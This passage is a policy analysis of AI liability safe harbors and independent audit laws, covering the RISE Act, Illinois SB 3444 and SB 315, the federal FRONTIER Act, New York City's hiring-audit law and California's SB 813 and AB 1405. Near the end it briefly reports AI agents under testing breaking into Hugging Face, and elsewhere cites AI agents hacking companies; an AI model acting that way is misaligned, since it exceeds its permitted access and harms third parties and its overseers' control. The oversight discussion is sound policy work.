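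Sen. Cynthia Lummis denied that her bill creates "blanket immunity", pointing to the disclosure it requires and the professional's duty to check the product's output (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals are better placed than ordinary users to catch its mistakes, and their clients can usually sue them. But they can only allow for weaknesses that the developer has found and described.

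No outsider has to test the product or check the card. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which is a low standard, given how poorly most developers scored in Wan and colleagues' transparency index. A developer could face a misrepresentation claim for knowingly publishing a false card, but it would be immune if it honestly reported a few weak tests and its competitors' tests were equally weak.

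The specification would be more useful to outsiders than the card, because a researcher with an ordinary account could compare a model's behavior with the rules its developer had given it. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each redaction in writing.

The update rule, however, gives developers a reason not to look hard for failures. The 30-day period for a new failure starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that turns testers away has fewer deadlines to meet. A developer that misses a deadline loses its immunity only for harm that the missing update caused. A company that deliberately avoided learning of a danger might count as reckless, but the injured person would have to prove it.

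As of April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a science policy tracker, listed no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

### Illinois SB 3444: protection for the largest disasters

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing to train. It protects their developers from liability for "critical harms", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm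 must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The protection therefore applies only when the damage is very large. If an autonomous model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property, its developer could be liable for negligence under ordinary law, but if the damage reached $1 billion, the same developer, equally careless, could escape liability. The bill would thus weaken the financial reason to look for the harms that outside tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to prevent. Supporters could argue that claims of that size might bankrupt a company and that insurers are unlikely to cover them.

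A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report summarizing its assessments. The protocol would have to state "whether and how" the developer will use third parties, so a developer that won't use any could comply by saying so. Developers could also redact proprietary information. They would have to follow the protocol only until release, although a developer that ignored an obvious danger after that might be reckless.

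In Illinois, the developer could skip publication if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The EU code has a comparable exemption for "similarly safe" models, but a signatory must justify its use to the AI Office, whereas under the Illinois proposal nobody would examine the developer's reasoning until after a disaster.

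SB 3444 also has two shortcuts for developers that already have a similar protocol. A developer can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Or it can sign an agreement that lets a federal agency access its models for research and evaluation, and release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

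Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a developer that signed the EU code use it to defeat the largest claims in the state, turning a European regulatory credit into an American liability safe harbor. The code itself doesn't protect signatories from private claims. It requires outside testing for the most capable models, but SB 3444 would have protected a developer for agreeing to be bound, and didn't expressly withdraw that protection if the developer later broke its promise.

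Only the federal shortcut specifically requires an outsider to have access to the model, and it sets no minimum depth or duration for that access. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have qualified without opening their models any further. Both had signed the EU code, and in August 2024 both had agreed to give a federal testing institute access to their major new models. The bill would have rewarded them for decisions they had already made, though it might have kept them from withdrawing from those arrangements.

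A developer that takes one of the shortcuts is "deemed to have complied" with the subsection that contains both the publishing duties and the exclusion for reckless or intentional harm. Its lawyer could argue that the shortcut satisfies both, but courts would probably reject that reading because it would protect a company that caused a catastrophe on purpose.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, the day of its last deadline, without passing either chamber. Like Texas's testing defense and the one Colorado repealed, SB 3444 and the RISE Act would let a developer earn protection without inviting any private evaluator.

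### Illinois SB 315: compulsory audits

The same legislature passed SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits.

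The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements.

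The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires the developer to publish. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies. Security concerns justify some of these limits, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of pages of test records with the developer's public claims.

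The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor checking a developer's promise to test whether its model helps with bioweapons could ask for the test records but would have no clear right to repeat a test. The act does require the developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its transparency report to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. An auditor can therefore find out whether promised outside testing took place, even though the act doesn't set a minimum amount of it.

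The developer writes the framework, so it also writes much of the standard for its own audit. It can be penalized for breaking the framework, so a precise promise, such as 20 days of outside testing for every new model, is riskier for it than a promise to involve outsiders "where appropriate". The act limits the developer's freedom by listing ten subjects the framework must cover, including risks from models used only inside the company. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the information it reviewed, which helps readers recognize a superficial audit.

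Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Under California's SB 813, by contrast, a developer that buys an audit can keep the results private until it wants to use them in court.

In Illinois, a clean audit gives a developer no defense, presumption or reduction in fines. The act doesn't let private people sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A published audit that describes "material deviations" from the framework could therefore help an injured person prove negligence. A developer worried about such findings could decline the audit under a voluntary program, but in Illinois it can only try to influence who the auditor is and what the auditor sees.

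The act offers one kind of regulatory credit. The state must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are equivalent to its own, and a developer that declares it will follow one of them counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it does so. A federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so the developer avoids duplicate work but must still be audited.

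Penalties are modest, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. If the law required deep access, a company that didn't fully provide it would save $2.7 million on the earlier invented figures, more than the maximum first penalty. Later penalties would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above 90%. The act doesn't list denying an auditor access as a violation, though the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the act requires.

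### Congress: audits every six months

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft uses California's term, independent verification organization (IVO), but would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to use one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, would license the IVOs. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, each large developer would have to use a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its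 precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Illinois only requires auditors to check compliance, so a developer there can pass its audit with a weak framework if it follows that framework faithfully.

IVOs would have timely access to unredacted materials and other information reasonably necessary for their work, and would have to describe any limits on their assessment. The federal center could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model. An IVO would also have to revise its conclusions if, for example, a model showed unexpected capabilities. These provisions address a weakness of yearly audits, since a developer may release several models between them.

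According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the draft would give IVOs immunity from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Developers would remain liable, so the draft avoids the liability gap that worried Brundage and colleagues. The immunity might persuade more organizations to audit the riskiest companies, but a careless IVO would face little penalty beyond losing its license.

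In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among its sponsors. It splits the work in two:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the previous 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its own framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |
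| Access | Materials, records, staff, systems and other necessary information | The same, on request, with any significant limits described in the IVO's report |

"Systems" is an important addition because it could include the model itself. The bill doesn't guarantee a version without safeguards or a minimum testing period, but an IVO that wanted to run its own tests would have a much better argument than an auditor in Illinois. The penalties for breaking the access rule would also be stronger. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A developer that blocked access for 30 days would risk up to $30 million, so a chance of just over 9% of receiving the maximum penalty would be enough to outweigh a saving of $2.7 million.

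But the bill would also make candor riskier for developers. An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. A developer that gave an IVO deep access might be giving it the evidence for such an order. That is the rule's purpose, but it would give developers a strong reason to argue over what is "reasonably necessary".

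The IVO's standard would also be difficult to apply. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and even more easily about how to weigh that chance against the value of faster drug research. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, which would determine how much discretion IVOs have.

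The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows.

### Overriding state law as a reward

The June draft would override only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI, and injured people could still bring ordinary negligence claims. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to have the greatest effect on the three state laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would be harder to tell whether the draft overrode a chatbot law that required a company to change how it trained its model.

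The July bill is more specific and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary lists the same three laws as targets and doesn't mention an expiry date.

Overriding state law could be seen as a reward to the whole industry for accepting federal audits. It would currently spare developers few audits, because only Illinois requires them, and Illinois would already accept compliance with an equivalent federal law. For now, federal audits twice a year would add work for the largest developers. The override would be worth more if other states also required audits. If five states each required a separate $1 million audit, replacing them with one federal audit at the same price would save a developer $4 million a year.

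However, every developer would save the same $4 million, whether it gave its auditor a month with the model or three days with a stack of files. Overriding state law may help to get a compulsory audit through Congress, but it gives an individual developer no reason to make the audit a good one, so that incentive would have to come from the access rules and penalties.

A three-year limit on overriding state law would give the industry a shared interest in the system's success, since Congress might let states regulate again if the audits proved meaningless. That incentive would be weak, because one company could benefit from the others' good behavior without matching it, and a permanent override would remove it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft.

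### IVO bills in other states

Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, has also promoted IVOs outside California. In a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the organization claims that the idea is advancing through "bills, study measures, and pilots from California to Connecticut". These are very different achievements, since a study doesn't license an auditor or give a developer any credit.

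Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up a licensing system for IVOs. The law that passed in 2026 only directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study a possible framework. Fathom's campaign has therefore produced a law outside California, but not a working program. It may have had more influence on the federal draft, which gives IVOs a central role but omits the legal defense for developers that Fathom first advocated in California.

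### Anthropic and the White House accord

Anthropic has also moved toward supporting mandates. In August 2024, the company and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. By June 2026, when it published its plan for evaluators' access, Anthropic was calling for evaluation to be compulsory.

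A company that already pays for outside testing with deep access has commercial reasons to want it required, because its competitors would then have to pay too. The cost would weigh more on smaller competitors, which is a reason for the revenue thresholds in the Illinois and federal texts. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it makes Anthropic's support for compulsory testing easier to believe than pure altruism would.

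The federal government has continued to rely on developers' consent. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order creating a voluntary framework for some developers to share models with the government before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, so signing it can't by itself give a company a defense in court, and breaking it carries no fine.

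Meta's signature is the most notable because the company had refused to sign the EU code. But an external auditor can review a company's controls without running its model, so Meta could honor the accord and still deny outside evaluators access to its unreleased models.

None of these measures gives a developer a larger reward for deeper access:

| Measure | Reward for the developer | Condition | Access for outsiders | Position in early October 2026 |
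|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 text | Affirmative defense against all but intentional misconduct | Certificate from a private body | Developer's reports of risks and incidents; no set access to the model | Replaced |
| SB 813, as enacted | Audit is relevant in lawsuits but not conclusive | Audit that follows an identified standard | None specified | Law; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 |
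| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish and update a model card and specification | None | No action recorded by April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for critical harms | Publish a protocol and report, or use the EU or federal shortcut | None, except a federal agency's under the federal shortcut | Back in the Assignments committee since May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, apart from credit for following an equivalent federal rule | Compulsory yearly audit | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
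| Great American AI Act draft | No individual reward; three-year override of state laws on model development | Compulsory IVO audit every six months | Unredacted materials and other necessary information | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | No individual reward; override of state rules on the same subjects | Compulsory yearly audit, plus IVO assessment for the largest developers | Materials, records, staff and systems | In a House committee in September 2026 |
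| White House accord | None in law | Voluntary signature | An external auditor | Signed by six companies |

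## Rules meant to keep AI audits from becoming a formality, 2026

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo yearly audits. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits since July 2023 of AI that scores or ranks applicants for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to compare its results by sex and race, and they must post a summary on their websites and notify applicants. Researchers who searched for these audits found very few.

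### New York City's missing audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the audits about four months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked everything the students collected and, with help from Consumer Reports, emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

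A study of 391 employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the counts were 14 and 12. Only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers software only if an employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 replied that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a lawbreaker from a company with nothing to audit. Their sample also came mostly from companies that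 hire Cornell graduates, and the students never applied for a job, so they couldn't see notices sent only after an application.

The published audit results were suspiciously good. In American discrimination cases, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 80%. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail that test. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had published a report with ratios under 80% in two categories but took it down before the students began.

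An employer may have sound financial reasons to hide a finished audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, while a published report with a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a much larger lawsuit. No federal body had offered a safe harbor to employers that published audits under a local law. The data from Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back bad results, but together with the interviews they are fairly direct evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps audits from the public. Liability safe harbors are supposed to solve that problem, but here the applicants whom the software had rejected would have given up their claims.

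The law also requires little of the auditor. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules specify that audits use historical data but let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's code and training data. An auditor can therefore complete the audit by counting past results in a spreadsheet.

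A December 2025 report by New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, also faulted the city's enforcement, calling it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Among 32 companies, the city's consumer protection department had found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT company's blog.

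The department relied on complaints and received two in two years. It also had trouble recognizing violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants can hardly complain about software if they don't know that it scored them. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, DCI Consulting reports.

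Null compliance is less likely among the largest AI developers, because there are few of them and regulators know who they are. It could still arise through exemptions. A signatory to the EU code can decide that a new model is similarly safe to an old one and skip outside testers, and the public may never see its reasons. In California, where audits are voluntary, the public can't conclude anything from a missing audit.

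### California's two classes of auditor

The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to get an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 covers anyone who sells covered AI audits, which are reviews of internal controls that SB 813 also defines. SB 813 adds rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argued that nobody should expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework".

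SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, though it can still hire a different IVO the next year.

Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, it costs the IVO an expected $500,000, even though the fee is the same for a harsh or lenient report. If the IVO expects $4 million in future profit from all its clients, a lenient report is more profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the designation by more than 12.5 percentage points.

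The state can suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Government Operations Agency must write the procedures. It has to consider false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, failure to follow appropriate standards, poor records, security lapses and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any bad audit, but the agency would have to hear about it, and it doesn't routinely receive the audits. SB 813 also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the work, as the checkers in Gujarat did. The bill doesn't settle what happens to an IVO's earlier audits if it loses its designation. They would probably still count as evidence in lawsuits, because the clause on evidence depends on the standard the auditor followed and doesn't mention designation.

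SB 813's test of independence is looser than the EU code's. Both rule out operational and management dependence, but the EU code also rules out financial dependence, while SB 813 only requires the agency to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An organization with a single paying client might therefore qualify. There are so few capable evaluators that a stricter rule might have left the state with none to designate.

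CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for ordinary auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors must give the state their contact details and certifications, a list of the laws they audit under, and a standard procedure, from which they may remove trade secrets. They must also ensure that each audit team has the skills for the job, but the act doesn't require the state to check this before registering an auditor.

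The act also tries to separate auditors from the companies they examine. An auditor can't evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran for the client. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can start one the week after they sign the report. An auditor who hopes to work for the client therefore still has a reason to be lenient. An early draft required a 12-month wait after the audit, and KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* described that wait as part of the law, but the enacted text doesn't include it.

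At the end of the audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report that includes:

- the audit's scope and objectives
- its results and the documents that support them
- steps that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the client followed its own safety standards, if the audit covers them
- the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence, information, systems or access

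A client can still give the auditor only three days and a folder of policies, but the auditor must by law record any material gap in access. This requirement is the most useful safeguard against box-ticking. Licensed accountants can meet most of the requirements by following their own profession's rules, as long as their reports address the same subjects. The state's accountancy board handles complaints about these accountants.

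An auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist. In August 2025 BSA, the software trade group that later opposed SB 813, objected to an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was "immature". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the laws, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against a defined set of expectations. Both are right that registering auditors doesn't give auditors standards to audit against. But the state would have waited a long time for mature standards, and rules on conflicts of interest can work without them.

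### The governor's deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites recent cases of AI agents hacking companies and of people apparently trying to use AI to make biological weapons.

| Task | Deadline in the statutes | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to AI safety laws | None | November 16, 2026 |
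| Publish criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Bar unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

Registration will therefore be optional for the first 13 months. The order also sets no date for designating the first IVO. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before both 2027 deadlines. His successor could revoke the order, and the statutory dates would then apply.

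The recommendations could matter more than the dates. The agency has to advise on whether it would be feasible and effective to require large frontier developers to:

1. host designated IVOs on their premises for periodic audits and evaluations
2. have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified, under standards that an IVO considers adequate
3. build a "kill switch" for their models, whose effectiveness an IVO would keep checking
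4. report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four outside experts who will advise on the recommendations. One is Gillian Hadfield, whose original plan for private regulators was mandatory. The others are Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who have all worked for or advised the federal government. The legislature would still have to pass any change, and no IVO could start work until the state had written its criteria and designated one.

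An on-site IVO would have much more time than evaluators had in 2025. It could watch a developer test a model and ask staff about it the same day, and it might see models that the developer uses only internally. But evaluators who spend a year in a developer's offices may come to share its employees' view of which risks are acceptable. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would have to learn the developer's systems. The order doesn't address who would choose the IVO or pay for it.

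### What the rules leave to the contract

New York City, California and Illinois answer the same practical questions differently, and California leaves the most to the audited company and its auditor.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer | Audited company | Developer |
| Depth of access | Auditor decides, using historical data | Not set; the report lists material gaps | All materials reasonably necessary |
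| Publication | Employer posts a summary | No duty to publish | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| How often | Within a year of using the software | Not set | Every year |

All three laws let the audited company choose its auditor. Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO that independence depends on whether an auditor "can tell the truth without consequences", regardless of who pays. By that test, an auditor the client can drop after a bad report isn't fully independent. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors, but none of the three laws includes a similar rule.

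An evaluator may also depend on the developer for the tools it needs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press extract on California State Senator McNerney's website, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

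Without OpenAI's help, METR would have needed $400,000 before paying any staff, more than the shallow check cost in the earlier hypothetical example. This doesn't show that METR went easy on the company. Still, free credits from a developer are hard to reconcile with SB 813's rule on payment at market rates. An IVO could avoid the question by buying the credits and adding their cost to its fee, but the money would still come from the developer.

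Developers and auditors can also negotiate how deep the access goes. AB 1405 requires auditors to report gaps, but only those that matter to the audit they agreed to do, so a shallow audit can look complete if its scope is narrow enough. For example, an auditor hired to check whether staff sign the right forms before a release doesn't need a version of the model without safeguards, so its absence isn't a gap the auditor has to report.

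Neither California law gives auditors a right to publish their findings or forbids them to, so publication depends on the contract, and a developer will usually want a confidentiality clause. AB 1405 protects employees of an audit firm who report misconduct to the state, but only if they believe their own firm is breaking the act. An auditor who discovers that a developer is hiding a dangerous capability would have to look for protection elsewhere. Even a duty to publish would have to be enforced, since some New York employers apparently paid for audits and kept them private.

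California's laws don't set an expiry date for an audit or void it when the developer updates the model. Pira suggests repeating audits every six to 12 months. That may suit hiring software, but a leading AI developer can release several models in a year. An audit of internal controls should be more likely to remain valid after a small update than a test of what the model can do. The EU code handles model changes better because it requires signatories to repeat the affected parts of their testing after a material change.

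SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits that companies have already obtained for similar purposes. Mondaq expects the clause to bring significant savings to companies with certificates under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, though they would have to check for gaps between the two sets of requirements. The clause applies to a section about becoming an IVO, so it may help developers less than Mondaq expects. If the agency reads it broadly, a certificate that reveals almost nothing about a model could earn credit.

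### Credit that rises with access

Lawmakers could discourage shallow audits by rewarding them less. Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 paper, from the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), includes a four-level scale that lawmakers could use. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can support, and auditors need more access at each higher level. Charnock and colleagues' access levels could be used the same way for model evaluations. A statute could then offer no benefit for a document review, a modest one for 20 days of access to a version without safeguards, and a larger one for access to the model's internals and full records.

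No American law in force does this, and even the two-tier version of SB 813 gave both kinds of audit the same status in court.

The hypothetical developer described earlier shows how such a scale might work. It expects to face $20 million a year in claims and has a 50% chance of losing, so each percentage point off that chance saves it an expected $0.2 million a year. Suppose the 20-day test costs $1.2 million.

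| Check | Cost | Reduction in the chance of losing | Value of the reduction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and ordinary queries | $0.3M | None | $0 | –$0.3M |
| 20 days, version without safeguards | $1.2M | 8 points | $1.6M | $0.4M |
| Deep access | $3.0M | 20 points | $4.0M | $1.0M |

The developer chooses deep access, even though the reward is less than half the 45 points an affirmative defense was worth. Injured people keep most of their chance of winning in court. Under the law California enacted, the right to present the audit is worth about two points however deep the audit goes, so the developer buys the cheapest check.

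Damaging findings reverse this result. Assume again that there is a 30% chance that deep testing documents a serious flaw that the developer doesn't fix in time, that a claimant with the report wins 80% of the time, and that the 20-day test would have missed these flaws. The findings then cost the developer an average of $3 million a year ($20 million × 0.3 × 0.5), and deep access loses $2 million. To make deep access the best choice again, the credit would have to cut the chance of losing to below about 13%. A credit that strong would be close to the defense that opponents attacked in 2025.

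Prompt repairs would allow a much smaller credit. If the developer fixed enough flaws to reduce the 30% to 10%, a credit that cut the chance of losing to just under 28% would be enough. Lawmakers could encourage this by withdrawing the credit from developers that miss a repair deadline. Rewarding repairs as well as access is probably a better use of the credit than rewarding access alone.

A start-up can't spend $3 million on an evaluation, so if only deep access earned protection, it would go mainly to the largest companies. Lawmakers could reserve the scale for developers above a revenue threshold, as Illinois does with its audits. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix, because rewarding deep access doesn't increase the number of people who can use it. Brundage and colleagues consider their top two levels not yet feasible, so no developer could earn credit at those levels yet.

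Another objection is that deep access increases the risk of leaks to thieves and rival developers. The precautions that Charnock and colleagues recommend reduce that risk, and California can withdraw the designation of an IVO with lax security. The law could allow access to the most sensitive material only on the developer's premises. A developer that still refused access would lose the larger credit but could continue to sell its model.

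Somebody would also have to decide which level an audit had reached. If the developer and its auditor decided together, both would gain from overstating it, and "access to internals" might mean a single supervised afternoon. The EU's AI Office already receives a description of the access each evaluator had, so it could judge an audit's depth when it considers a fine. In California, if a developer presented an audit to a jury and had to hand over the report, the other side's lawyer could read the jury the list of gaps that AB 1405 requires.
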